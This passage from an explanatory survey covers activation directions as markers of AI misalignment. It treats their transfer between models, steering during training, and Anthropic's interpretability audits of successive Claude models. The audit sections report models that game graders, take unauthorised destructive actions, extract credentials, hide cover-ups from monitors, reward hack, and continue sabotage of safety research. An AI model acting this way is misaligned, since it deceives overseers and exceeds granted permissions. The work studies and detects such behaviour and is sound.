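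The average leaves out a fourth run, whose model gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent ones, too few to compute a direction from. Drake and Eberstadt also report conflicting results about which models respond to steering. In one experiment, steering a base model mostly made it incoherent. In a later one with recalibrated steering strengths, the base model became misaligned and both instruction-tuned models resisted. A direction can evidently keep some of its meaning in a related model, but it isn't clear which related models will show it in their behaviour.

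Retraining alone also changes a direction. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the insecure-code training with different random seeds, the cosines between the directions were 0.75 to 0.84. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a marker with a separation of 3 in one run would have a separation of about 2.4 in the next, and would catch 77% of cases instead of 91%. This is the best a developer could expect after repeating the same training on the same model.

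Directions from different bad datasets had much less in common. Activations vary far more along some directions than along others, so any two directions estimated from them may lean towards the same few and have a high cosine. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. For example, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If activations typically vary ten times as much along the first axis as along the second, dividing the first coordinate by ten turns the directions into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. Whitening lowered the cosine between the directions for bad financial and bad sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest whitened cosine between any two datasets was 0.27, for insecure code and bad medical advice. The high cosines that other studies found among models trained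 on bad advice could also shrink under whitening, if those studies did not already apply a similar correction.

Ablation gave a similar result. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing the insecure-code direction did not reduce it. Li and colleagues had found that the equivalent ablation in Olmo made misalignment worse. Related models share a representation space, but their misalignment may still lie along different directions in it.

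### When training shifts the normal reading

Drake and Eberstadt also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. When they trained the instruction-tuned model on the same insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. LoRA moved the model's activations towards the misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it.

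The insecure code had little to do with the shift away from the misalignment direction, because full fine-tuning on secure code produced almost the same shift. The average cosine between the change in activations and that direction was −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code. So a harmless change of training method can lower the marker's intercept.

This shift can be as large as the signal. The most misaligned LoRA model, which had rank 1, read 15.1 units higher along the direction than the model it came from, while full fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the reading by 16.1 units. If a fully fine-tuned model then acquired a fault that raised its reading by 15 units, it would end up close to where the original model started, and a threshold set on the LoRA models would miss the fault. Full fine-tuning doesn't always hide a fault this way. When done on bad medical advice, it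 made the model misaligned and raised its reading along a misalignment direction. But because the shift can hide a fault, a developer needs harmless models from the new training process before reusing an old threshold.

### Steering away from misalignment during training

Chen and colleagues reduced bad traits by adding a persona vector while a model trained on bad data. Drake and Eberstadt tried the reverse. They subtracted the misalignment direction throughout Qwen2.5-7B's training on bad medical advice, then stopped when training ended. Average misalignment over three runs rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, with a high of 51.2%. With random directions of the same size, it was between 15.5% and 19.4%.

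This probably happened because training compensated for the suppression. The data still rewarded bad advice, so with the direction suppressed, the weights had to change more to produce it, and the extra change remained after the steering stopped. Preventative steering works for the opposite reason. A reading taken while a developer is suppressing a direction could therefore look reassuring even though the model is getting worse.

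Removing the direction from the activations throughout training did help when Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with LoRA. 2.0% of its coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction, though this comparison comes from a single run. They suggest that the misaligned persona was a dispensable shortcut for learning insecure code but an integral part of how the model learned bad medical advice. The experiments also differed in model size, training method and intervention, so there may be other explanations.

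### Borrowing a direction from a less restricted relative

When a model won't produce the answers needed to compute a direction, researchers can extract the direction from a related model instead. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* describes this for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which refused to write evil answers, so the standard procedure had no activations from such answers to average. The researchers instead used a public version fine-tuned to put completing a task above honesty and consent. When instructed to be evil, its answers averaged 55.6 out of 100 for evil, compared with 3.8 under the opposite instructions.

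Adding the vector built from this version to the original gpt-oss-20b raised evil scores to an average of 61.6 at the best layer and strength. The prompts in this test never told the model to be evil, so the rise can't simply reflect obedience. The scores had a standard deviation of 44.4, close to the maximum possible for that average, so most answers were either very evil or hardly evil at all. In some of the low-scoring answers, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content, then changed course.

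This is a promising way to build markers for the faults that are hardest to detect in a finished model. But the study has no random-vector control, used gpt-oss-20b itself to judge the answers, and tested only steering. Detecting a trait in a related model can fail even when the two models share coordinates, as Gilg and colleagues found when their preference probe stopped working on a version of Qwen-3.5-122B they had fine-tuned to be a sadist.

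### Linear maps between models

To translate a direction between separately pretrained models, researchers run the same texts through models A and B, record a pair of activations for each text, and find a matrix M and an offset b such that

x_B ≈ M x_A + b.

Ridge regression chooses the M that minimizes squared error plus a penalty on large entries, which makes the fit more stable when there are few texts. A stricter method lets M rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses such maps and argues that language and vision models match approximately up to a rotation.

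The map treats steering vectors and probes differently, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains. A steering vector δ is a change in the activation. If we add it in model A and translate, the offset cancels:

M(x_A + δ) + b − (M x_A + b) = Mδ.

So the vector to add in model B is Mδ. A probe, by contrast, gives each activation a score, w · x_A. To score an activation from B, we must first translate it back into A's coordinates with a second map, x_A ≈ N x_B + c. The score is then

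w · (N x_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · x_B + w · c,

where Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns swapped. The direction to read along in B is therefore Nᵀw.

Suppose model B stretches the first axis of our toy model, model A, to twice its length and leaves the second unchanged. The flattery direction (3, 1) becomes (6, 1) for steering but (1.5, 1) for reading. In A, the activations (4, 2) and (3, 6) have dot products of 14 and 15 with the flattery direction. In B, these activations become (8, 2) and (6, 6). Their dot products with (1.5, 1) are still 14 and 15, but their dot products with (6, 1) are 50 and 42, which reverses their order. The steering and reading directions would be the same if B only rotated A's activations. Otherwise, a developer who transfers a marker as if it were a steering vector may rank conversations wrongly.

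The constant w · c doesn't affect the AUC, but leaving it out shifts the intercept, so a developer who wants to keep the old threshold has to include it.

A good way to test a map between models is to fit it on ordinary text unrelated to the property of interest. The map cannot learn the property from such text, so the transferred direction works only if the two models represent the property in corresponding places. The study of rotations adds a useful control, a map fitted to deliberately mismatched pairs. If a direction transferred by the mismatched map works as well as one transferred by the real map, the correspondence between the models does not explain the transfer.

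### Ten properties in five model families

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, avoid fitting a map. They describe each activation by its relation to 300 reference texts, called anchors, much as we might describe a house by its bearings from known landmarks instead of by its position on a particular map. For each model, they subtract the average anchor activation μ and compute the cosine with each anchor aᵢ:

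coordinate i = cos(h − μ, aᵢ − μ).

Every model then has the same 300 coordinates, whatever the size of its residual stream.

Kim and Han tested ten properties in five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. They held out each model in turn, trained probes on the other four models' anchor coordinates, and applied the probes unchanged to the held-out model.

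| Property | Texts compared | Average AUC in Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi | AUC in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful and harmless requests | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics problems and other exam questions | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Scientific reasoning | Science questions and non-science questions | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Factuality | Factual questions and opinion questions | 1.00 | 0.83 |
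| Sycophancy | Sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Toxicity | Toxic comments and news articles | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment | Positive and negative reviews | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Emotion | Angry and joyful texts | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Gender bias | Biased and unbiased examples | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Racial bias | Biased and unbiased examples | 0.97 | 0.65 |

The mean AUC was 0.95 in the first four families and 0.74 in Gemma. Under our bell-curve assumptions, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch about 75% of cases in the four families and 23% in Gemma. Another probe correctly identified which of the ten properties a text belonged to 83% of the time in the four families and 16% of the time in Gemma, compared with 10% for guessing. Directions for the same property had an average cosine of 0.79 among the four families and 0.19 between them and Gemma, with some pointing in roughly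 opposite directions. Kim and Han don't explain why Gemma differs. Its smaller version also differed from the other models, so the size they chose isn't the reason.

Four families out of five is an impressive result for probes that were not trained on the new model. It shows that different models represent many kinds of text similarly, which is necessary for a marker of dispositions but far from sufficient. The labels describe the texts, not the behaviour of the model processing them. A toxic comment differs from a news article in subject, length and style, and any competent language model will represent those differences. Similarly, a model that always gives in to users and one that never does could both distinguish sycophantic examples from other text.

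Kim and Han may also have improved the probes' results by choosing, for each model, the layer where its directions agreed best with those of the other families. Computing that agreement seems to require labelled examples from the new model, which a developer may not have for a hidden fault.

To test behaviour by steering, they averaged the other models' directions for refusal, converted the result into Mistral's coordinates, and added or subtracted it. Between the strongest negative and positive settings, Mistral's refusal rate rose by 22 percentage points on the original kind of request and by 43 and 46 points on two other benchmarks. A random direction had little effect. So at least one direction that influences behaviour can transfer between model families.

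### Mapped directions and random directions

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) applied linear maps to a fault produced by training. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on insecure code. Before fine-tuning, 4 of 115 replies contained unrequested code or something resembling it. Afterwards, between 43 and 76 did.

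In each model, Syed took the difference between the average activations before and after fine-tuning. Steering against the resulting direction removed the unwanted code from between 21 and 51 of the replies. Random directions of equal length had little effect in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, but in Gemma the outcome depended on which random direction he used.

Syed then used ridge regression to map each direction to the other three models. In six of the twelve combinations, the mapped direction reduced the number of replies with unwanted code, by 13 to 46. But in all six, a random direction of the same length achieved at least half the reduction. The mapped directions therefore worked mostly by disrupting the model, which doesn't require them to represent anything specific. In Qwen, the direction mapped from Gemma worked slightly better than Qwen's own, leaving 27 replies with unwanted code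 instead of 32.

This kind of false success is easy to get with this measure. Syed added each vector in the last layer, at the final token of the prompt, where any large enough vector may stop the model from starting its reply with code. He counted code by searching for patterns in the text, so a reply with bad advice and no code would count as an improvement.

He is more optimistic about detection, and suggests that a misaligned model from one family could help screen models from another. The mapped directions distinguished fine-tuned activations from original ones with 72% to 93% accuracy in eleven of the twelve combinations. But the test didn't include random directions as a control, and they might also do well. In Qwen, fine-tuning had moved the activations by about 95 standard deviations along the model's own direction. In a space with 2,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has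 a cosine of about ±0.022 with any given direction. If noise were equal in all directions, the activations would be separated along a random direction by 95 × 0.022, or about 2.1 standard deviations. That would give about 85% accuracy if the direction pointed the right way and 15% if it pointed the wrong way. The twelfth combination, from Qwen to Gemma, had an accuracy of 23%.

The maps were also fitted to little data. Syed used the same 115 prompts to find the directions, fit the maps and test the steering, even though each activation has well over a thousand numbers. The results for maps into Gemma were very uncertain. Llama's direction was 93% accurate there, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 97%.

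As a control, Syed fine-tuned Qwen on secure code and found an effect size of zero and an accuracy of exactly 50%. He takes this as evidence that the direction reflects insecure code and not fine-tuning in general. But a result of exactly zero could mean that the secure-code training changed nothing, which would make it a weak control. Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning on almost anything shifts a model's activations somewhat, and a difference in means should detect at least a small shift.

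Syed cites earlier work by Jiralerspong and Bricken that transferred a sycophancy vector between Llama and Qwen using a crosscoder, which is more flexible than a linear map. He notes that this work also lacked random controls. So far, the best evidence for transfer between model families concerns kinds of text and the refusal of harmful requests. For misalignment that comes from training, only one test of steering had proper controls, and the transferred direction did no better than those controls.

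Kim and Han's probes transferred worst to Gemma, and none of the three directions that Syed mapped into it reduced its unwanted code. Before relying on a map, a developer could test it on properties that are easy to label in any model, such as sentiment or subject matter. If directions for those don't carry over, there is little reason to trust the mapped direction for misalignment. Success would be weaker evidence, because a map can work for sentiment and still fail for a disposition.

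### Carrying the vector or the recipe

A developer can build a new vector by the same procedure instead of translating an old one. This reuses the trait description, the contrasting prompts, the judge and the rule for choosing a layer, but not the old vector.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* applied the persona-vector procedure to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 15 in gpt-oss, so using the same layer number for both would have been a poor choice for one of them. The paper classed a trait as natural if the model already showed it strongly, steerable if a vector could bring it out, and intractable if neither was true. The two models had almost identical profiles for 17 traits of a therapist, but differed considerably for 19 general traits, such as sarcasm and optimism. In Qwen, 16 of the general traits were steerable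 and 3 natural. In gpt-oss, 7 were steerable, 7 natural and 4 intractable, and the procedure produced no vector for evil.

Running the recipe again takes only about ten hours on one graphics processor for each trait, and it avoids the errors of mapping a vector between models. But it fails when the new model won't display the trait, as with evil in gpt-oss. A translated vector doesn't have this problem because it comes from a model that did display the trait.

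The recipe also gives each model its own scale. Suppose sycophantic answers average 3 along last year's vector and 40 along this year's. The difference might only mean that the new model's activations are larger in magnitude. The developer can use the new vector to compare conversations within the new model, but can't say whether that model is more sycophantic than its predecessor without calibrating both vectors on models with known faults. When developers reuse a method on successive models (see "Developers' audits of successive released models"), the old thresholds may not apply.

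Using both a translated vector and a newly built one would provide a check on the readings. If both ranked the same conversations in the same order, the readings would be less likely to come from an error in the map or a quirk of the new prompts. If the rankings differed, at least one would be wrong, though the comparison wouldn't show which.

### Testing a marker on the next release

None of the five transfer studies described here set out to test a marker on a model's true successor, such as its next numbered release. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed single training runs. Drake and Eberstadt, and the researchers who worked on gpt-oss, moved directions between related models. Kim and Han varied model family and size, and Syed varied family.

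Carrying a direction to a successor model could be easier or harder than in any of these cases. If the developer keeps the pretrained weights and changes only the post-training, the old coordinates should mostly still apply, and the main risks are a shifted intercept and a fault that lies along a new direction. If the developer pretrains again, the direction must be mapped from the old model's activations to the new one's. The two models may resemble each other more than models from different companies do, because they share much of their data and training methods. But the new model may have gone through much longer reinforcement learning, which none of these transfer experiments reproduces.

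A developer could test whether an old direction and threshold still work by applying them unchanged to the new release and to copies of it with a deliberately added fault. The transfer experiments suggest two further controls: harmless copies given the same amount of extra training and, if a map is needed to translate the old direction for the new release, random directions translated by the same map. A developer that keeps its old models already has most of what this test requires.

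## Developers' audits of successive released models

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on the model's capabilities and safety. Its 2026 cards include readings from inside the models, so they show how one developer uses internal signals from release to release. Anthropic has mostly used these signals to find and explain particular incidents. It has rebuilt many of its tools between models, and the cards contain few internal measurements that a reader could compare across models.

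### Latents that changed during training

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes model diffing across several checkpoints from the model's post-training. Researchers inspected by hand the latents that had changed most. Latents for uncertainty and factual accuracy had become more active on honesty tests, and latents for scepticism about supernatural claims had become more active on sycophancy tests. Latents for AIs in science fiction had become less active on tests that tempt the model to misbehave as an agent, which may mean that the model associated these scenarios less with fiction.

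Anthropic saw no particularly concerning pattern. The method can detect such patterns, since Anthropic had used the same analysis on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found a dramatic rise in evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested.

The sycophancy result could easily reflect the topic of the conversations rather than sycophancy in general. Users in these tests often make unsupported claims, and a model might learn to doubt claims about ghosts while still praising bad poems. Anthropic also doesn't report steering with these latents, the step that singled out the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o.

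### Suppressing evaluation awareness

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass behavioural audits and still be unsafe. To check for this in Opus 4.6, Anthropic built four vectors for evaluation awareness and subtracted them while the model ran. One vector contrasted a prompt about an AI being tested with a prompt about an AI having a conversation. Another contrasted fictional scenarios with real ones, and the remaining two used a published set of prompts about evaluation. The team steered at every layer, at a strength of about a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer. Stronger steering began to degrade the output. As controls, the team used contrasts such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

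In Anthropic's automated audits, another model puts the target through many invented scenarios. Only the testing-versus-conversation vector had a clear effect in these audits. Subtracting it made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more often. Its misbehaviour rate was then higher than the normal rates of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but lower than that of Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase came from cooperation with harmful requests and harmful system prompts. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Sycophancy also stayed near zero.

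The increase may mean that Opus 4.6 would help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Anthropic also suggests that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises misuse in both tests and real use, in which case the vector disabled a useful safeguard. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Steering also left much of the awareness in place. Anthropic applied an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words, to 50 random tokens from each answer in the blackmail test. The steered model hardly ever mentioned being tested, but the oracle still found signs of awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts. The scoring rule probably inflates that share, because one mention among the 50 descriptions was enough to count a transcript as aware. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test on 2% of tokens, independently, 64% of transcripts would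 count as aware by mistake.

In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a similar experiment. Anthropic had released the model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity. The experiment used the same steering strength but new vectors, which represented awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Subtracting any of the three moderately increased misbehaviour, again mainly cooperation with misuse. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. Mythos Preview's good behaviour may depend less on recognising tests, or the new vectors may have captured less of that recognition.

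Anthropic had also retrained its oracle and renamed it an activation verbalizer. In the automated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, and in most of these the model didn't mention it. In ordinary coding work inside the company, the verbalizer detected awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns. This is a useful control, although the coding work was also less dramatic than the audits. A difference-in-means probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and correlated only weakly with judgments based on the verbalizer. At least one of the two methods must therefore often be wrong, and neither can serve as the standard for the other.

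### Monitoring latents during reinforcement learning

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored latents on a larger scale than before. Researchers listed concepts in advance, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and used automatically generated pairs of contrasting texts to find a latent for each. They later added latents that had stood out in particular incidents. At intervals during post-training, they sampled transcripts and flagged any in which a latent's highest activation exceeded the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts so that the team could discard groups in which Mythos Preview was only reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

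In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria that would determine its score, while a "strategic manipulation" latent was active. In another, the model lacked the tool it needed in a web browser, so it opened an application finder and used it to run commands directly. In a third, a bug had removed the tool for deleting files, so the model emptied the files instead. A latent for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it planned this. Emptying the files was a valid solution, but Anthropic worried that rewarding an action the model represents as wrong could encourage worse behaviour elsewhere, as in emergent misalignment.

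These cases show that latents can lead reviewers to problems, including faults in the training tasks, but not how many problems the latents missed. To estimate that number, reviewers would also have to check a random sample of transcripts with low latent readings.

A percentile threshold also ranks a model's transcripts against each other without measuring the model as a whole. If a developer recalibrates on each new model's transcripts, roughly 1% will exceed the threshold on any given latent, even if every transcript has become worse. Calibrating on a fixed set of transcripts from models known to be harmless would help, but the readings would be comparable only if the latents represented the same things in the new model.

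### Calm before destructive actions

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions that nobody had authorised, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. Anthropic studied these actions by cutting real transcripts off just before they occurred and letting the model continue, with and without steering. The steering used latents, persona vectors and emotion vectors. An emotion vector is a difference in means computed from stories about characters who feel the emotion.

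Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering it towards frustration, paranoia, or personas such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" made them rarer. The vectors seem to have worked by changing how often the model stopped to reason before it acted. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were on average more active, and negative emotion and careful persona vectors less active, in the turns before a destructive action than in those before a pause for thought in similar transcripts.

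A developer who monitored only for hostility or distress might therefore have felt reassured just before the damage. The disposition was closer to haste than to malice, and the persona vectors that predicted it would not have been obvious ones to monitor beforehand.

To see how post-training had affected such behaviour, the team then had both the pretrained and the finished model continue transcripts that led up to various misaligned actions. The finished model cheated on tasks and exceeded the user's request more often than the pretrained one, while concealment and destructive actions were somewhat rarer. A single disposition to misbehave would more likely have changed them all in the same direction.

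Anthropic found it hard to trace these changes to particular latents. The effect of steering with a latent often changed during post-training, and the shift in a latent's activation had no clear relation to its effect on behaviour. This is a serious problem for using latents as markers, because it arose within a single training run, where the coordinates should have stayed mostly the same. A latent could keep its direction and label while its relation to behaviour changed. In some cases, the team learned more by searching the training data for key phrases and commands. They concluded that at least some of the misbehaviour came from data that had rewarded very similar actions, rather than from a general internal mechanism.

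### The dual role of transgression latents

In one transcript, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit a signed code change, but the model had no access to the signing credentials. It eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A latent for unsafe and risky code was active at intervals and peaked when the model proposed this step.

Strong positive steering on that latent suppressed the search because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. We would expect strengthening the latent to make the search more likely. Negative steering also suppressed the search, but in that case the model tried ordinary methods without considering it. In some other scenarios, moderate positive steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering reduced it.

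Anthropic calls this a dual role. The latent seems to represent both the forbidden action and its wrongness. At low strengths it makes the action more salient, while at high strengths the association with wrongdoing triggers refusal. As evidence, Anthropic found that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the latent were all negative and agitated, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" the closest. Even these three had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the latent, so most of its direction has little to do with any one of them.

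The chance of a violation is roughly

P(violation) = P(considers it) × P(goes ahead | considers it).

Suppose that at a low reading of the marker, the model considers taking the credentials 10% of the time and takes them in 90% of those cases. At a medium reading, the figures are 60% and 70%, and at a high one, 95% and 10%. The chance of a violation is then 9% at the low reading, 42% at the medium one and 9.5% at the high one, so it would be wrong to assume a linear relationship between the marker and violations. An alarm that responds only to high readings would mostly flag refusals.

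Steering may exaggerate the problem, because it raises the latent's activation at every token, possibly beyond any level that occurs naturally. The latent was also highly active in a transcript where the unsteered model misbehaved, but Anthropic had picked that transcript because of the misbehaviour, and similar activation may be common in transcripts where the model refuses. To find out what high activation predicts, researchers would need to count violations and refusals among all transcripts with similar activation. Until then, high activation is useful for choosing transcripts to read, but is a poor basis for scoring the model.

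Low readings are also ambiguous, because a model trained until the latent stays inactive may have stopped considering forbidden actions or may have stopped recognising them as forbidden. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that its monitoring had revealed but never used the activations as a direct training signal. That was sensible because training on them could have weakened the recognition that leads to refusal.

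### Emotion probes and concealment

The most worrying transcripts from early versions of Mythos Preview involved cover-ups. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it added code to a configuration file. The code would run with greater privileges and then delete itself. In the other, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database and submitted it with a wider margin of error to avoid suspicion. Latents for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during the cover-ups. No concerning latents were active when the model wrote the search that accidentally exposed the answer, which suggests that latents can be used to distinguish the mistake from the cover-up. Anthropic did not observe this behaviour in the final version.

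Anthropic reported latents and verbalizer descriptions for these transcripts, but no emotion readings. For reward hacking after repeated failure, another kind of misbehaviour, it reported emotion vectors but no latents. Activation of a desperation vector rose as the model kept failing and fell once it found a way to cheat. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts* that this gap leaves two explanations open. The vectors might track internal states that work like emotions and drive behaviour. Or the model might represent its situation, such as how few options remain and whether anyone is watching, and the vectors might pick up only the part of that representation that people describe in emotional language.

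Under the second explanation, emotion probes could miss concealment. Suppose a toy model's activation has two numbers, the first representing everything the emotion probes can read and the second representing hiding something from a monitor. If the activation changes from (2, 0) to (2, 5) as a cover-up begins, the emotion reading stays at 2 while a latent that tracks the second number rises from 0 to 5.

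The strongest support for Peiris's view is that "paranoid" and "perfectionist" had the same effect on destructive actions, although one is an emotion and the other a personality trait. Both might put the model into a cautious frame. Peiris also cites a case in which vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. This is weaker evidence, because people also feel satisfied with wrong answers they believe are right. Peiris objects that the emotional account is hard to falsify if each kind of misbehaviour can have its own emotion, but an account that gives each kind its own situation is equally flexible.

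The paper contains no new measurements, but it proposes running the emotion probes on the cover-ups as a simple test. If the probes' readings did not change while the concealment latents were active, a developer could not rely on the probes to detect deception in those episodes, though emotion-like states might still drive other behaviour. Peiris also suggests computing the cosines between the concealment latents and the emotion vectors, but this would be less informative because directions with a low cosine can still give similar readings on real transcripts.

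### The same signals on later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, again covers large-scale monitoring of activations and the suppression of evaluation awareness. It also reports preliminary evidence that the model represented how its work would be graded without mentioning it. Anthropic had found the same in Mythos Preview. In one case, that model used macros in a script and defined an unused variable stating that it had used none. The verbalizer's output described this as a trick to mislead a grader. In another case, the output mentioned graders over about a tenth of the transcript, but Anthropic found no corresponding latent and suspected that its autoencoder was too small to have learned one.

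By July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described a different approach, based on the one Anthropic (2026) had used for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A Claude model investigated by reading transcripts alongside descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder, which includes an activation verbalizer. It looked for places where the descriptions contradicted Opus 5's stated reasoning or included information missing from Opus 5's output. Another Claude model grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. The main themes were unspoken thoughts about graders, awareness that an action was destructive, and awareness that a claim was invented. In one example, the descriptions suggested that Opus 5 believed the user had approved a deletion when nobody had.

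The investigator mostly read transcripts that behavioural monitors had flagged. This is a good way to explain known problems, but it can't reveal a disposition that produces no suspicious behaviour. The monitoring of Mythos Preview was better suited to finding such dispositions, because it sampled transcripts whether or not anything looked wrong.

| Signal | Opus 4.6 (February) | Mythos Preview (April) | Opus 4.8 (May) | Opus 5 (July) | Values comparable across models? |
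|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents that change during post-training | Inspected by hand | Repeated, with steering effects added | No separate section | Not among the analyses of internals | No |
| Suppressed evaluation awareness | Four vectors | Rebuilt as three new vectors | Repeated | Not among the analyses of internals | No, the vectors and scenarios changed |
| Unspoken awareness of tests or graders | Activation oracle | Rebuilt as a verbalizer | Repeated, as preliminary evidence | Rebuilt as part of a new pipeline | No, the tools and the choice of transcripts changed |
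| Large-scale monitoring of activations | Not at this scale | Introduced | Repeated | Replaced by descriptions of flagged transcripts | No |
| Emotion representations | Latents for panic and frustration | Rebuilt as emotion vectors | Repeated for questions about the model's circumstances | Not among the analyses of internals | Uncertain, though Anthropic compares some models |

A gap in the Opus 5 column doesn't mean that Anthropic has stopped using the signal. The company published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 later, in September, and has also published a card for Claude Opus 5.5.

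Anthropic compares internal readings across models mainly through emotion vectors. It reports that Mythos Preview represents its own circumstances less negatively than earlier models did. This comparison is uncertain because, as noted earlier, separately built vectors may not share a scale. In the other rows, Anthropic has reused a question or a method from one model to the next, but not a direction with a fixed threshold.

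### Limits on what outsiders can verify

Anthropic builds the tools, chooses the transcripts, interprets the readings and decides what to publish about its own products. It has published unflattering findings, including the cover-ups, but readers see only a small selection of the evidence. Many of the readings come from early versions of a model, so they may not describe the released version. Because Claude models do some of the grading and grouping, a blind spot shared by several Claude models could affect both the behaviour and its assessment.

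Researchers who choose latents after an incident already know what they are looking for, and a large autoencoder has so many latents that a few will seem to fit almost any story. In the case of the leaked answer, the researchers reported latents for "theft rationalization" and "just following orders". The list of concepts drawn up in advance for monitoring is less prone to this selection bias. The latents added after incidents would also be less prone to it if Anthropic kept the set fixed and tested it on incidents it had not yet examined.

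Outsiders can't run that test because they don't have the models' weights or activations. They can test behaviour, which gives much clearer comparisons between models. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early copy of Opus 5 and ran the same tests on four other Claude models. One test started each model partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples, or 0.1%, compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5, 1.7% for Mythos Preview and 0.8% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

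When the institute gave Opus 5 pairs of examples, one from its main test and one from real use, the model correctly identified which was which 95% of the time. Opus 5 rarely mentioned being tested unless asked, and the institute could not determine whether it silently recognised the tests and behaved better as a result. Independent researchers with access to the activations could investigate this by suppressing the same representations of evaluation awareness in all five models and rerunning the sabotage tests.
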